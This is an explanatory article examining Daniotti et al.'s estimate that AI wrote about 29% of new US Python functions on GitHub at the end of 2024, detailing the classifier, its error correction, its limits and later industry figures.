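# Daniotti et al.'s estimate of AI-written Python functions on GitHub

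## What the study counted

AI wrote about 29% of the new Python functions that developers in the United States added to public GitHub projects at the end of 2024. This estimate comes from *Who is using AI to code* (*Science*, 2026), by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna. They trained a classifier, a model that tells AI-written functions from human-written ones. Their study covers six countries and six years, and they also examined who uses AI most and whether it raises output. The 29% figure was the most widely repeated result, but press coverage often misreported it as a share of all code.

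### Functions and commits

Python is one of the most widely used programming languages. A function is a named, self-contained block of code that performs one task. Here is a short one:

```python
def average(numbers):
    """Return the mean of a list of numbers."""
    total = sum(numbers)
    return total / len(numbers)
```

The first line names the function and its input. The second describes the function for human readers, and the last two do the arithmetic. A developer can now write `average([2, 4, 9])` anywhere else in the program and get 5. Most functions in real projects are longer, and a large project has thousands of them.

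GitHub is the world's largest platform for collaborative software development. Developers keep their projects there with the history of every change. Each entry in that history is a commit, which is a saved set of changes with a date and the developer's name. A commit may fix a typo or add twenty functions. The history keeps both the old and the new text, so anyone with access can see exactly which lines a commit changed.

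The history does not normally show whether a person or a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text and code that can write both, wrote those lines. In the years the study covers, developers used LLMs in two main ways. They asked a chatbot such as ChatGPT for code and copied the answer into a file, or they used an assistant such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines inside the editor as they type. In both cases the commit carries the developer's name.

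### Why the authors measured code

Daniotti and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on surveys alone to measure how much programmers use AI. People may under-report their AI use, especially at work, to avoid being judged. Many surveys cover a single country, and surveys from different countries differ in when they ran and how they weighted their samples, so a gap between two national figures may have little to do with AI use.

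Randomized trials, which give an AI tool to some programmers and withhold it from others, are good at showing what the tool causes, but they typically treat everyone with access as a user. A programmer who opens the assistant once is counted the same as one who lets it write every function. Daniotti et al. wanted to know how intensively people use AI, and to follow the same people for years, whereas surveys and trials tend to observe them only briefly. Open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse, suits both aims because every contribution to it is "logged, timestamped, and traceable", according to the study's announcement by Corvinus University of Budapest, where Wachs teaches.

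This approach requires inferring authorship from the text of the code, and not all researchers think that possible. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, started from the premise that generated code is "virtually impossible to distinguish" from code that people write by hand, so they looked for places where developers said they had used AI. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) similarly searched GitHub for comments with wording such as "generated by" or "written with" an AI tool, and ended up with 35,278 comments attached to blocks of Python or JavaScript code.

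Credits of this kind are good evidence of AI use, but they can't give the share of all functions written with AI because they miss developers who use it without saying so. A classifier can estimate that share, but the 29% figure depends on the classifier's accuracy, which the next section covers.

### The developers in the sample

Daniotti and colleagues gathered every commit that 100,097 developers in the United States made to open-source Python projects. For China, France, Germany, India and Russia, they randomly sampled 2,000 developers per country for each year from 2019 to 2024. These samples add 60,000 developers, which gives the total of 160,097 in the article's abstract. From the developers' 31 million commits, they extracted 5 million functions.

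The American figure thus rests on far more data than the others. The first version of the paper, a preprint posted in June 2025, attributes the smaller foreign samples to the cost of computing. It also describes the foreign data as user-years. If the yearly draws were independent, some developers may appear in more than one year, and the number of distinct people would be a little under 60,000.

According to the preprint, Daniotti et al. determined where developers lived from the location they enter in their GitHub profiles. As a check, they compared the number of users per country on this measure with the number implied by internet addresses, and the two matched closely. The match is reassuring about the country totals but less informative about developers who leave the field blank. Those developers are outside the sample and may use AI more or less than those who fill it in.

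The study covers only Python code in public projects, so it includes companies' code only where they develop it in the open. Python makes up about 17% of the code on GitHub, by the estimate the study uses.

### Which functions count

Thirty-one million commits yielded only 5 million functions, roughly one for every six commits. Many of the changes developers make on GitHub are small, such as correcting a line, renaming something or editing a settings file. Daniotti et al. wanted functions whose text was essentially new, because a classifier that reads a whole function is little help in determining who changed one line of it.

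According to the preprint, Daniotti et al. kept a function only if a commit had changed over 80% of its lines. A brand-new function always passes because all of its lines are new. An existing ten-line function passes if the developer changes nine lines, but not if the developer changes eight. The *Science* article describes the functions more loosely, as ones that users "created or substantially changed". The "new functions" in the headline estimate therefore include old functions that somebody rewrote almost completely.

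The rule leaves out a good deal of programming. A developer who fixes a bug by changing two lines of a fifty-line function adds nothing to the count, whether or not ChatGPT found the bug. The rule also leaves out code that sits outside any function, such as the short scripts that many analysts write as a plain list of instructions.

It is hard to say which way these omissions skew the result. If developers use AI mostly to write new functions and make repairs themselves, 29% overstates AI's share of all code changes. If they use it just as much for repairs, the omissions make little difference. The estimate is about writing functions, so it would be a mistake to apply it to maintenance, which takes up much of a working programmer's day.

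### What "AI-written" means

A function is AI-written, in the strict sense, if an LLM produced its code. Daniotti et al. trained their classifier on functions that people wrote, many of them in 2018, before capable coding models existed, and on functions that an LLM wrote entirely. They did not deliberately include functions that mixed human and LLM code.

Some real functions mix human and AI work, and for these the label means more loosely that the finished function looks more like the LLM's examples than the human ones. The authors' wording shifts accordingly. The abstract says AI "writes" the functions, while the body of the article says the classifier identifies code written with "substantial AI assistance". The Complexity Science Hub press release, *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, says developers create functions "with the support of AI systems". *AI Writes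 Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, from IT:U, the Austrian university where Neffke is a professor, uses "writes" in the headline and "had assisted" in the text.

These phrases mean different things. A developer who writes a function alone and then asks a chatbot to review it has had AI support, but the AI has written none of the function. "Substantial AI assistance" seems the fairest description of what the classifier can detect, although the article gives no number of lines at which assistance becomes substantial.

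The replication files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), list a number between 0 and 1 for each American function under the heading "ai_share". A value of 0.6 is better read as the classifier's score for the whole function than as a sign that AI wrote 60% of its lines, because the study did not establish authorship line by line.

Suppose a developer asks ChatGPT for a function, pastes the answer into a file and commits it unchanged. The function passes the 80% rule because every line is new, and it is AI-written on any reading because an LLM wrote all of it. This is also the situation closest to the classifier's training examples. The classifier will still miss some functions of this kind and wrongly flag some human-written ones, and Daniotti et al. correct for both errors when they compute the share of AI-written functions.

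Functions written with autocomplete are harder to classify. With the `average` function above, a developer might type the name and description and let Copilot supply the two lines that do the arithmetic. Half the lines would be the developer's, but the working part would come from an LLM. That is surely substantial assistance, and a good classifier should flag it. If the developer had typed everything up to `return total` and Copilot had finished the line, it would be odd to call the function AI-written. Cases between these two are ambiguous, and the classifier's result depends on how the finished text looks, not directly on how many keystrokes Copilot saved.

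How the study counts a rewritten AI draft depends on when the rewriting happens. If a developer rewrites the draft before committing it, only the final text reaches GitHub. Changing a few variable names will probably not hide the draft's origin, but a thorough rewrite may, and the function is then counted as human-written. If the developer commits the draft first, it is counted, probably as AI-written. A later rewrite is counted as a second function, probably as human-written, but only if it changes more than 80% of the lines. The 29% therefore describes functions when they entered a project and gives little indication of how much AI-written text remained a year later.

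### Functions, developers and lines of code

The share of functions written by AI can differ greatly from the share of developers who use AI. Suppose ten developers contribute ten functions each, and AI writes 29 of the 100. If nine developers use AI for three functions each and the tenth uses it for two, 100% of the developers use AI. If two developers use AI for all their functions and a third uses it for nine, only 30% do. Surveys usually report the share of people who use AI, which is one reason their figures can be far higher than this study's estimate without contradicting it.

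The share of lines can differ just as widely, because each function counts once whatever its length. If the AI-written functions among the same 100 have 5 lines each and the human-written ones have 20, AI wrote about 9% of the lines. If the lengths are reversed, AI wrote about 62%.

TechRadar's *AI coding assistants are getting ever more popular* opened with the claim that AI assistants write "30.1% of US Python code", and only later explained that the figure referred to functions on GitHub. The Complexity Science Hub's own headline mentioned neither GitHub nor Python. Daniotti and colleagues are more careful. When they use the 29% to estimate the monetary value of AI coding tools to the American economy, they state their assumption that open-source Python is representative of code in general.

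### The preprint and the *Science* version

TechRadar's 30.1% figure is the preprint's estimate for the United States. Daniotti et al. changed both the sample and the result before publication.

| | Preprint (June 2025) | *Science* version (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 80 million | 31 million |
| Developers | 200,000 | 160,097 |
| US share of functions written by AI, end of 2024 | 30.1% | 29% |

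An intermediate version of the abstract covered 170,000 developers and already put the AI-written share of American Python functions at 29%. That share barely changed while the number of commits fell by more than half, so it does not seem to depend on the exact make-up of the sample. This is only modest reassurance, because both versions use GitHub data and detect AI in much the same way, so an error in the method could easily affect them equally.

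*Science* received *Who is using AI to code* on 19 June 2025, accepted it on 29 December, and published it online on 22 January 2026 and in print on 19 February. The abstract reads "Currently, AI writes an estimated 29% of Python functions in the US", which a reader could easily take to mean early 2026. The data stop at the end of 2024, so the figure was already more than a year old when the paper came out. The longer summary in the print issue has the correct date. The press release dates the 29% to "early 2025" in one sentence, but elsewhere quotes Neffke putting it in the last quarter of 2024.

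## How the classifier recognises AI-written functions

Daniotti and colleagues assembled a ground-truth set of functions whose authorship they knew, and trained a neural network on it to tell human-written functions from AI-written ones. The network's ability to recognise AI code depends on those examples, and its test scores are informative only if the examples resemble real code.

Daniotti et al. outline the method in *Science*. Most of the specifics, such as the number of functions and the names of the LLMs, come from the preprint, and some may have changed in revision.

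### The training examples

Daniotti and colleagues started with about 4,000 human-written Python functions. They drew some at random from 2018 GitHub code, written before capable coding models existed. The rest came from HumanEval and HumanEval-X, two sets of short programming problems with solutions by human programmers. Researchers normally use these sets to test how well LLMs can program.

Daniotti et al. added the HumanEval functions because programming style changes, and a classifier trained only on 2018 code might mistake newer human habits for signs of AI. The addition probably didn't help much. The original HumanEval has only 164 problems, so most of the 4,000 functions must date from 2018, and solutions to short puzzles don't closely resemble code from working projects. Better recent examples are hard to find, though, because nobody can be sure that a GitHub function from 2024 contains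 no AI-written code.

For the AI examples, Daniotti et al. made a counterpart of each human function in two steps. They asked one LLM to describe in English what the function does, including its input and output. They then gave only the description to another LLM and asked it to write a program that does the same thing. The preprint lists GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, all from OpenAI, but does not specify which model did which step.

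For the `average` function, the description might be "takes a list of numbers and returns their mean". From that alone, an LLM might write this:

```python
def calculate_average(numbers):
    """
    Calculate the average of a list of numbers.

    Args:
        numbers (list): The numbers to average.

    Returns:
        float: The average, or 0 if the list is empty.
    """
    if not numbers:
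        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

This version does the same job as the original, but its name is longer, its description lists the input and output in a fixed format, and its code handles an empty list, which would crash the original. None of these features proves that AI wrote the function, since many careful programmers write this way. A classifier can combine many such weak signals, including ones a human reader would not notice.

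Each human function is matched with an AI version on the same subject, so the classifier can't use subject matter to tell them apart and has to learn differences in how the code does the job. If the human examples came from web servers and the AI examples from mathematics exercises, the classifier could score very well by recognising web servers, but it would be useless on GitHub, where people and LLMs write both kinds of code.

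Earlier approaches had the same LLM describe the human code and write the new version. An LLM that still has the human code in its input can carry over variable names, comments or the order of the steps, which makes the AI examples needlessly similar in style to the originals. Daniotti et al. avoided this by splitting the job between two LLMs, so that only an English description of the code passes from one to the other. Some human choices may still survive, for instance if the description goes through the original's steps one by one.

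### From code to a score

A neural network works on numbers, so Daniotti et al. used GraphCodeBERT, an existing language model for code, to convert the text of each function into numbers. GraphCodeBERT uses the function's tokens, which are short pieces of text such as `return` or `total`, and its comments, which are notes for human readers. It also uses the data flow, a map of where each variable gets its value. In the original `average`, `total` gets its value from `numbers`, and the result comes from both. Renaming `total` to `s` changes the tokens but not the data flow.

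GraphCodeBERT turns all this into a long list of numbers that represents the whole function. On top of it, Daniotti et al. added a classification layer, which computes two weighted sums from the list: one for "AI", here called `a`, and one for "human", here called `h`. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

```
score = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(h))
```

If `a` and `h` are equal, the score is 0.5. If `a` is 2 and `h` is 0, the score is about 0.88, so the classifier rates the function as probably AI-written.

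Training finds weights that give AI-written functions high scores and human-written ones low scores. The training program takes 32 functions at a time, compares their scores with the true labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The measure of error, called cross-entropy, is much larger for confident mistakes. A score of 0.88 gives an error of about 0.13 if an LLM wrote the function and about 2.1 if a person did. Daniotti et al. went through the training functions ten times.

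Daniotti et al. adjusted GraphCodeBERT's own parameters as well as those of the new layer. GraphCodeBERT's makers designed it to represent what code does, so without this adjustment, two functions that do the same thing would tend to get similar lists of numbers whoever wrote them. The approach follows an earlier detector, GPTSniffer, which used an older model called CodeBERT in much the same way.

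The classifier processes at most the first 512 tokens of a function and ignores the rest. Most functions fit, since 512 tokens cover perhaps fifty lines of ordinary Python. The score for a 200-line function, however, depends only on the opening part, even if a developer wrote that part by hand and ChatGPT wrote the rest.

### Performance on held-out functions

Daniotti and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the ground-truth set and evaluated it on the other 20%, where it reached an ROC AUC of 0.96. If every human function had exactly one AI counterpart, the full set had about 8,000 functions and the evaluation set about 1,600.

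ROC AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the cut-off for counting a function as AI-written changes. The true positive rate is the fraction of AI-written functions that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the fraction of human-written functions that it flags. The classifier's ROC AUC of 0.96 means that it gives a randomly chosen AI-written function a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

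ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the number of errors also depends on the cut-off, so a ROC AUC of 0.96 does not mean that the classifier is right 96% of the time. Suppose three human-written functions score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three AI-written ones score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The order is perfect, so the ROC AUC is 1, and a cut-off of 0.5 sorts all six correctly. Halving every score leaves the order and the ROC AUC unchanged, but the highest score is then 0.4, so the same cut-off misses all three AI-written functions.

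A lower cut-off would detect the AI-written functions that the classifier misses, but it might also flag more human-written code in a realistic sample where the scores overlap. Estimating the AI share requires the actual true and false positive rates, whereas a high ROC AUC only guarantees that some cut-off offers a reasonable balance between them.

Daniotti et al. also report an "Average Rate of True positives" of 0.95 in *Science*. If this is the true positive rate, the classifier finds 19 out of 20 AI-written functions in the ground-truth set. But the wording is unusual, and the corresponding sentence of the preprint gave 0.969 for a different measure, average precision, which is the share of flagged code that is really AI-written, averaged over many cut-offs. Neither version gives a false positive rate alongside these numbers. The replication data, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?*,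 include a file of functions with their true labels and the classifier's predictions, so other researchers should be able to calculate the false positive and false negative rates.

The classifier's reported scores are probably a little too high. According to the preprint, Daniotti et al. saved a version of the classifier after each of the ten training passes and kept the one that did best on the evaluation functions. The reported scores apparently come from the same functions, so part of that version's lead may be luck. Choosing among only ten versions can't have raised the scores much. It matters more that the evaluation functions came from the same three OpenAI models, and the same instructions, as the training functions.

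### Newer models and real conversations

Before publication in *Science*, Daniotti et al. added tests on less familiar code, some of it from newer LLMs. File names in the replication data show that these were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek, and GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI. The selection is fairly demanding because none of the four contributed to the original training examples, two come from companies other than OpenAI, and o3 works through a problem at length before it answers.

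Daniotti et al. also tested the classifier on WildChat, a public collection of more than a million real conversations with ChatGPT. In the ground-truth set, another LLM wrote every request for code as a tidy description. A real user might type one vague sentence, paste in broken code or ask for changes over several messages, and the resulting code may look different. The WildChat file names mention GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and the classifier was trained on output from both. Unlike the other test, which covers unfamiliar models, the WildChat test therefore mainly shows whether realistic requests affect the classifier's performance.

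Daniotti et al. report that the classifier also correctly identifies code from these sources, "albeit with somewhat lower accuracy". Retraining it on code from the newer models improved its performance. The size of the drop in accuracy is given only in the supplement. It matters because the national estimate uses error rates from the ground-truth set. If the classifier misses more AI-written functions on GitHub than in that set, the estimated AI share will be too low.

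The benefit of retraining is encouraging for anyone repeating the study with later data, but it also suggests that the original classifier loses some accuracy as new models come out. This is a limited problem for the 29% figure, since developers in 2024 could not yet use Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or o3. They could use other models missing from the training set, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the tests on newer models are the closest evidence of how well the classifier detects code from those. The loss of accuracy may also be larger for models that are popular in particular countries.

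### Unfamiliar data and mixed authorship

Even with these additions, most of the evidence for the classifier comes from functions that Daniotti et al. produced in a controlled way, as is common in the field. According to *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-code detectors, most studies introduce a new detector together with a dataset made for it, often covering only a few programming languages and LLMs. The results may be impressive but offer "limited insight" into how the detector would perform elsewhere. The criticism about programming languages does not apply to Daniotti et al., who use their classifier only on Python, but the small number of LLMs used to produce the training examples is a real weakness.

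In independent tests of other AI-code detectors, some classifiers with F1 scores above 0.94 on data like their training set scored only 0.24 to 0.41 on unfamiliar data. The F1 score combines how much of the AI-written code a detector finds with how often its flags are right, and a perfect detector scores 1. Much of the difficulty came from moving between programming languages, so a classifier that works only on Python is unlikely to drop that far. The tests did not include the classifier that Daniotti et al. trained, so they indicate which situations are risky but not how many errors it makes.

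How well a detector works also depends on the kind of code it was trained on. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of over a million code samples in seven programming languages, including output from 43 coding models. An article on this work by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where Orel is a researcher, *Can we tell when AI wrote that code?*, reports that a detector trained only on algorithmic problems struggles more on general open-source code and research code, and vice versa. This mildly favours Daniotti et al., because most of their human examples come from GitHub projects like those they went on to analyse. The problem would be much more serious if they had relied mainly on HumanEval.

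The classifier's ROC AUC of 0.96 may partly reflect how recognisable GPT-3.5-turbo's code is, because that model is one of the three in the ground-truth set. Detectors that use simple structural measurements, such as the ratio of comments to code, have also reached 0.96 on code from GPT-3.5, but only about 0.68 to 0.80 on code from newer models. The effect may be small, because GraphCodeBERT takes in much more than a few measurements and the set also includes code from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. A separate ROC AUC for each of the three models would help settle the question.

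Functions that people and LLMs wrote together are harder to classify, because Daniotti et al. did not deliberately train the classifier on them. Copilot's suggestions continue a file that already contains the developer's names, layout and habits, and LLMs tend to follow the style of the text before them. The LLM that wrote the training examples worked only from an English description. Code from an assistant may therefore look more human than any of the AI-written examples in the ground-truth set.

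Research suggests that detectors perform poorly on code that mixes human and AI writing. On Python files in which human-written and AI-written lines alternate, the better of two leading detectors achieved an F1 score of 0.56 for single lines and 0.48 for larger chunks. That task is harder than Daniotti et al.'s because it requires finding the AI-written lines, whereas they need only one score for the whole function. Still, the low scores show that a few lines reveal little about their author. If an LLM contributed three lines to a twenty-line function, the classifier may well label the function human-written, and that label may be correct.

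Orel and colleagues accounted for this problem by including code that people and LLMs wrote together, and samples in which an LLM deliberately imitates human style. According to MBZUAI, off-the-shelf detectors that seem adequate on ordinary samples struggle with the disguised ones. Most GitHub developers have little reason to hide their use of AI, so deliberate disguise is probably rare, but thorough editing could make AI-written code similarly hard to detect.

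Daniotti et al. can reply that the classifier still worked in extra tests on unfamiliar models and real requests, and that it doesn't need to be right about every function. A teacher who uses a detector to accuse a student of cheating needs that verdict to be correct, but an estimate for a whole country can be accurate despite many wrong verdicts if the researchers know how common each kind of error is.

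This is a good reply on models and requests, but it does not cover functions written partly by AI and partly by a person. The WildChat code is ChatGPT's unedited output, and neither of the added tests includes suggestions that Copilot made inside a half-written file. A proper test would need functions with a record of who wrote each line. Volunteers could provide that record by letting their editor log every suggestion they accept and every change they make before committing the code.

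## From flagged functions to a share of code

The classifier flags some human-written functions and misses some AI-written ones, so Daniotti and colleagues use its true and false positive rates on the ground-truth set to convert the fraction of GitHub functions it flagged into an estimate of the AI share. The 29% estimate therefore depends on whether those rates also hold for real code from 2024.

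### The correction

Let `s` be the AI share, `t` the true positive rate and `f` the false positive rate. Let `d` be the detection rate, the raw fraction of functions that the classifier flags. AI-written functions make up a fraction `s` of the sample, and the classifier flags a fraction `t` of them. Human-written functions make up the remaining `1 - s`, and the classifier flags a fraction `f` of those. Adding the two groups gives the detection rate:

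```
d = t*s + f*(1 - s)
```

In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues rearrange this to find `s`, the only unknown. Subtracting `f` from both sides gives `d - f = s*(t - f)`, and dividing by `t - f` gives the formula they use throughout the study:

```
AI share = (detection rate - false positive rate)
           / (true positive rate - false positive rate)
```

If people wrote every function, every flag would be a false positive, `d` would equal `f`, and the formula would give 0. If AI wrote every function, `d` would equal `t` and the formula would give 1. Epidemiologists use the same correction, which they call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

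Daniotti et al. do not state the false positive rate, so the rates in this example are only illustrative. Suppose the classifier has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 8%, and it flags 330 of 1,000 functions. The AI share is then (0.33 − 0.08) / (0.95 − 0.08), or 28.7%. This means AI wrote 287 functions, of which the classifier flags about 273, and people wrote 713, of which it flags about 57. The raw rate of 33% is too high because the classifier wrongly flags more human-written functions (57) than it misses AI-written ones (14).

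The result changes if the real error rates differ from the assumed ones:

| Detection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 95% | 8% | 28.7% |
| 33% | 95% | 12% | 25.3% |
| 33% | 80% | 8% | 34.7% |

The estimated share is more sensitive to the false positive rate than to the true positive rate. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point lowers the share by about 0.8 points, while lowering the true positive rate by one point raises it by only about 0.3 points. The false positive rate has more effect because people wrote most of the functions, so a small change in how often the classifier flags human code affects many of them.

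Daniotti and colleagues describe the formula as a correction to averaged probabilities, so they may have averaged the classifier's scores instead of counting the functions above a cut-off. The algebra is the same either way. If the average score is 0.33 on GitHub, 0.95 for the AI-written functions in the ground-truth set and 0.08 for the human-written ones, the share is again 28.7%. Averaging avoids the choice of a cut-off, but it still requires AI-written and human-written functions to have the same average scores on GitHub as in the ground-truth set.

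### What the confidence intervals cover

The *Science* article's graph of AI use over time has 95% confidence intervals, but Daniotti et al. do not say in its caption which errors these include. The replication files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?*, list a standard error for each country's corrected share in each year, but Daniotti et al. do not explain in the files' description how they calculated it.

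Sampling error, the uncertainty from examining only some functions, is probably tiny for the United States. With 100,000 functions in a quarter and the illustrative rates above, it would be about 0.3 percentage points either way. The actual error would be somewhat larger because functions by the same developer tend to resemble each other.

The error rates are estimates from a much smaller sample. If the evaluation set had about 800 human-written functions and the classifier flagged 8% of them, the real rate for functions of that kind could easily be between 6% and 10%. A two-point error in this rate alone would shift the AI share by about 1.5 points, roughly five times the sampling error. It is unclear whether the published intervals include this uncertainty.

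An interval calculated from the ground-truth set cannot account for the possibility that real code differs from that set. In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues argue that their estimates for whole countries are relatively precise because the errors for individual functions average out over large samples. This is true of random errors, but if the classifier flags 12% of human-written functions on GitHub and the formula assumes 8%, the estimate is too high by the same amount whether the sample has ten thousand or ten million functions.

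Research on prose gives some idea of how large such errors can be. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) compares ways to estimate how much of a collection of peer reviews AI wrote. The best method that judged each text separately, as Daniotti et al.'s classifier does, was off by 6.2% on familiar data and 11.2% on unfamiliar data. A method that estimated the share for the whole collection directly was off by 1.8% and 2.4%. These figures don't carry over to the 29% because they come from prose rather than code, but they suggest that a classifier-based share can be wrong by several points and that the error grows when the data change.

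### Changes in human style

Most of the human-written examples come from 2018, and the most obvious change in the data since then would be in how people write Python. The later HumanEval functions that Daniotti et al. added do little to correct for this.

Here is a version of the `average` function that a person might well write today:

```python
def average(numbers: list[float]) -> float:
    """Return the mean of a list of numbers."""
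    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The first line now specifies a list of decimal numbers as input and one decimal number as output. Python has supported the notation `list[float]` only since 2020, so a 2018 function is very unlikely to contain it. If it appears in even some of the AI-written training examples, the classifier may treat it as a sign of AI. It would then falsely flag a developer who adopted the notation in 2022 more often than one who writes in the old style.

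LLMs may also change how people write code. A programmer who reads ChatGPT's answers every day could start using long variable names and describing every input, as ChatGPT does. The classifier might then flag code that this programmer wrote without help. The estimated AI share would be too high because it would include code that AI only influenced.

Other differences push the estimate down. Copilot's suggestions and code from newer models are probably harder to recognise than the AI-written examples in the ground-truth set, so the true positive rate on GitHub would be lower than the rate used in the formula. The upward and downward errors could partly cancel, but nobody has measured either on code from 2024.

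### The 2020 baseline

The best evidence that the correction works is its estimate for 2020. Capable coding assistants were not yet available, so the AI share should have been close to zero, and the preprint's estimate for the United States is 0%.

This is a test because the formula does not automatically give zero. If the true false positive rate on GitHub had been 12% and the formula had used 8%, the estimate for 2020 would have been about 4.6%. The result therefore suggests that the false positive rate from the ground-truth set was about right for ordinary GitHub code then, including code by many thousands of developers whose work was not in the training data.

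The 2020 baseline is less informative about 2024, because the false positive rate could have risen from 8% to 12% as human style changed. The curve would still begin at zero, but on the illustrative numbers the final share would be 25.3% instead of 28.7%. The baseline also can't be used to estimate the true positive rate, because there was almost no AI-written code in 2020 for the classifier to detect.

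### The jumps after releases

The estimated share rises sharply after the preview of GitHub Copilot in 2021, the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the arrival of GPT-4 and similar models in 2023. Programming habits usually spread over years, as developers upgrade their tools and copy their colleagues, so a change in human style would not produce sudden rises at those moments. The jumps are therefore strong evidence that the classifier detects AI use.

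The curve's start at zero and the timing of its jumps are much weaker evidence about its level. If the true positive rate is 80% rather than 95%, every point on the curve should be about a fifth higher, but the curve would still start at zero and jump at the same times. Slow changes in human coding style could also account for some of the growth between the jumps.

Comparing countries helps limit how much of the estimate a change in human coding style could explain. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the AI share in China was 12% at the end of 2024. Suppose, as an extreme case, that Chinese developers used no AI, so every flag there was false, and that human-written code triggers false flags equally often in both countries. The formula gives a corrected American share of (29 - 12) / (100 - 12), or about 19%. This is too low, because Chinese developers certainly used some AI. Even in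 the extreme case, a worldwide change in human style could not explain most of the American figure. The weakest assumption is that style changed equally in both countries.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* includes a similar comparison. The estimated share of AI-written sentences in peer reviews rose significantly at machine-learning conferences after ChatGPT's release but not at the journal *Nature*, so a general shift in how reviewers write is unlikely to explain the rise.

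A more direct test would be to run the classifier on recent code from projects that forbid AI-written contributions. If contributors mostly obey the rule, the detection rate should be close to the current false positive rate. If some break it, the detection rate would still be a rough upper limit on the false positive rate.

### From Python functions to software in general

Even a perfect estimate for Python functions would not justify the Complexity Science Hub headline about "almost one-third of new software code". The headline also omits that the figure is for the United States, and the study found lower shares in the other five countries.

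Python makes up a small share of all code, so measuring only Python is a serious problem for estimating how much of all code AI writes. Daniotti et al. put Python's share at 17%, based on GitHut 2.0, a site that ranks programming languages by their activity on GitHub. Their link leads to the site's ranking by pull requests, which are proposals to add a set of changes to a project, so 17% is a rough stand-in for Python's share of the amount of code. If AI writes 29% of Python code, Python contributes about 5 percentage points to the total AI share. The rest depends on languages that the study did not examine. The total would be about 17% if AI wrote 15% of the code in those languages, and about 34% if it wrote 35%.

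The share of AI-written code in other languages could be lower or higher than in Python. LLMs learned from a lot of public Python, and many Python users are scientists and analysts who program as a means to an end and may be glad to hand the work over. Engineers who write software for cars or pacemakers have stricter rules about where code comes from. But JavaScript web developers do a lot of the routine programming that LLMs are good at.

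AI may write a different share of the code inside companies than of public code, even in the same programming language. Some employers restricted chatbots for fear of leaking secrets, while others bought assistants for all their staff and encouraged their use. Daniotti et al. argue that open-source code is still informative because most commercial software builds on it, and because developers use GitHub to collaborate and to show their skills to employers. These are good reasons to care about open-source code, but they don't show that AI writes the same share of private code. Daniotti et al. acknowledge that adoption may differ in other programming languages.

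### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Daniotti et al.'s evidence for generalising is that the 29% is "remarkably similar" to rates claimed for coding at large technology companies. In *Science* they name Microsoft and Amazon, and say the match increases their confidence that the findings hold more widely.

For Microsoft, they cite a news article from 30 April 2025. The day before, the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a conference that software had written perhaps 20 to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories. Taken literally, this rough estimate covers all the code in the repositories, most of which is older than ChatGPT, whereas the study counts only new functions. Nadella may have meant new code, but even then his remark doesn't make clear what counts as written by software.

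The second company differs between versions of the paper. The preprint names Google and the *Science* version names Amazon, but both cite the same *New York Times* article, which is about programmers at Amazon. Neither version states the company's figure or explains how the company calculated it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2025 that well over 30% of the code its engineers submitted involved accepting AI suggestions. A function in which an engineer accepts one suggested line could count towards such a figure, but Daniotti et al.'s classifier would probably label it human-written.

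The company figures therefore make it plausible that AI was writing a substantial part of professional code by early 2025. But they are too loosely defined to support a number as exact as 29%, and 20% or 35% would fit them about as well.

### Measures from 2026

Later figures are mostly higher, but they count different things. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out whole programming tasks with little supervision. These traces include an agent's configuration files and commits that name it as co-author. GitHub reported how many pull requests agents started, and Google gave a figure for its new code. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reported a figure that the AI company Anthropic had disclosed in a securities filing.

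| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti et al. | New Python functions by US developers in public projects | End of 2024 | 29% |
| Robbes and colleagues | GitHub projects with traces of coding agents | 2026 study | 22–29% |
| GitHub | Pull requests started by agents | September 2026 | Over 40% |
| Google | New code at the company | 2026 | 75% |
| Anthropic | Code contributions at the company | September 2026 | Over 90% |

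The result from Robbes and colleagues is similar only by coincidence and doesn't confirm Daniotti et al.'s estimate. They count a project if it has a single trace of a coding agent, even if the agent wrote only one function in a thousand. They miss projects whose developers paste in large amounts of code from ChatGPT, because this leaves no such trace. The share of projects could therefore be far above or far below the share of functions. Counts of declared AI use in critical software packages can differ from the share of functions in a similar way.

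GitHub's figure covers work that an agent began, in any programming language and regardless of how much a person changed it afterwards. It doesn't measure the size of each contribution. It includes a pull request that an agent opened to update one version number, but not one that a person opened with fifty new functions mostly written by Copilot. Many developers also add code to their own projects without opening a pull request.

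Google and Anthropic measure something closer to a share of code, but they measure it in private projects, among staff with unusually good access to AI. Anthropic's engineers build the model whose output they are counting. These figures describe the companies furthest ahead in using AI, and an average American developer on GitHub could be far behind them.

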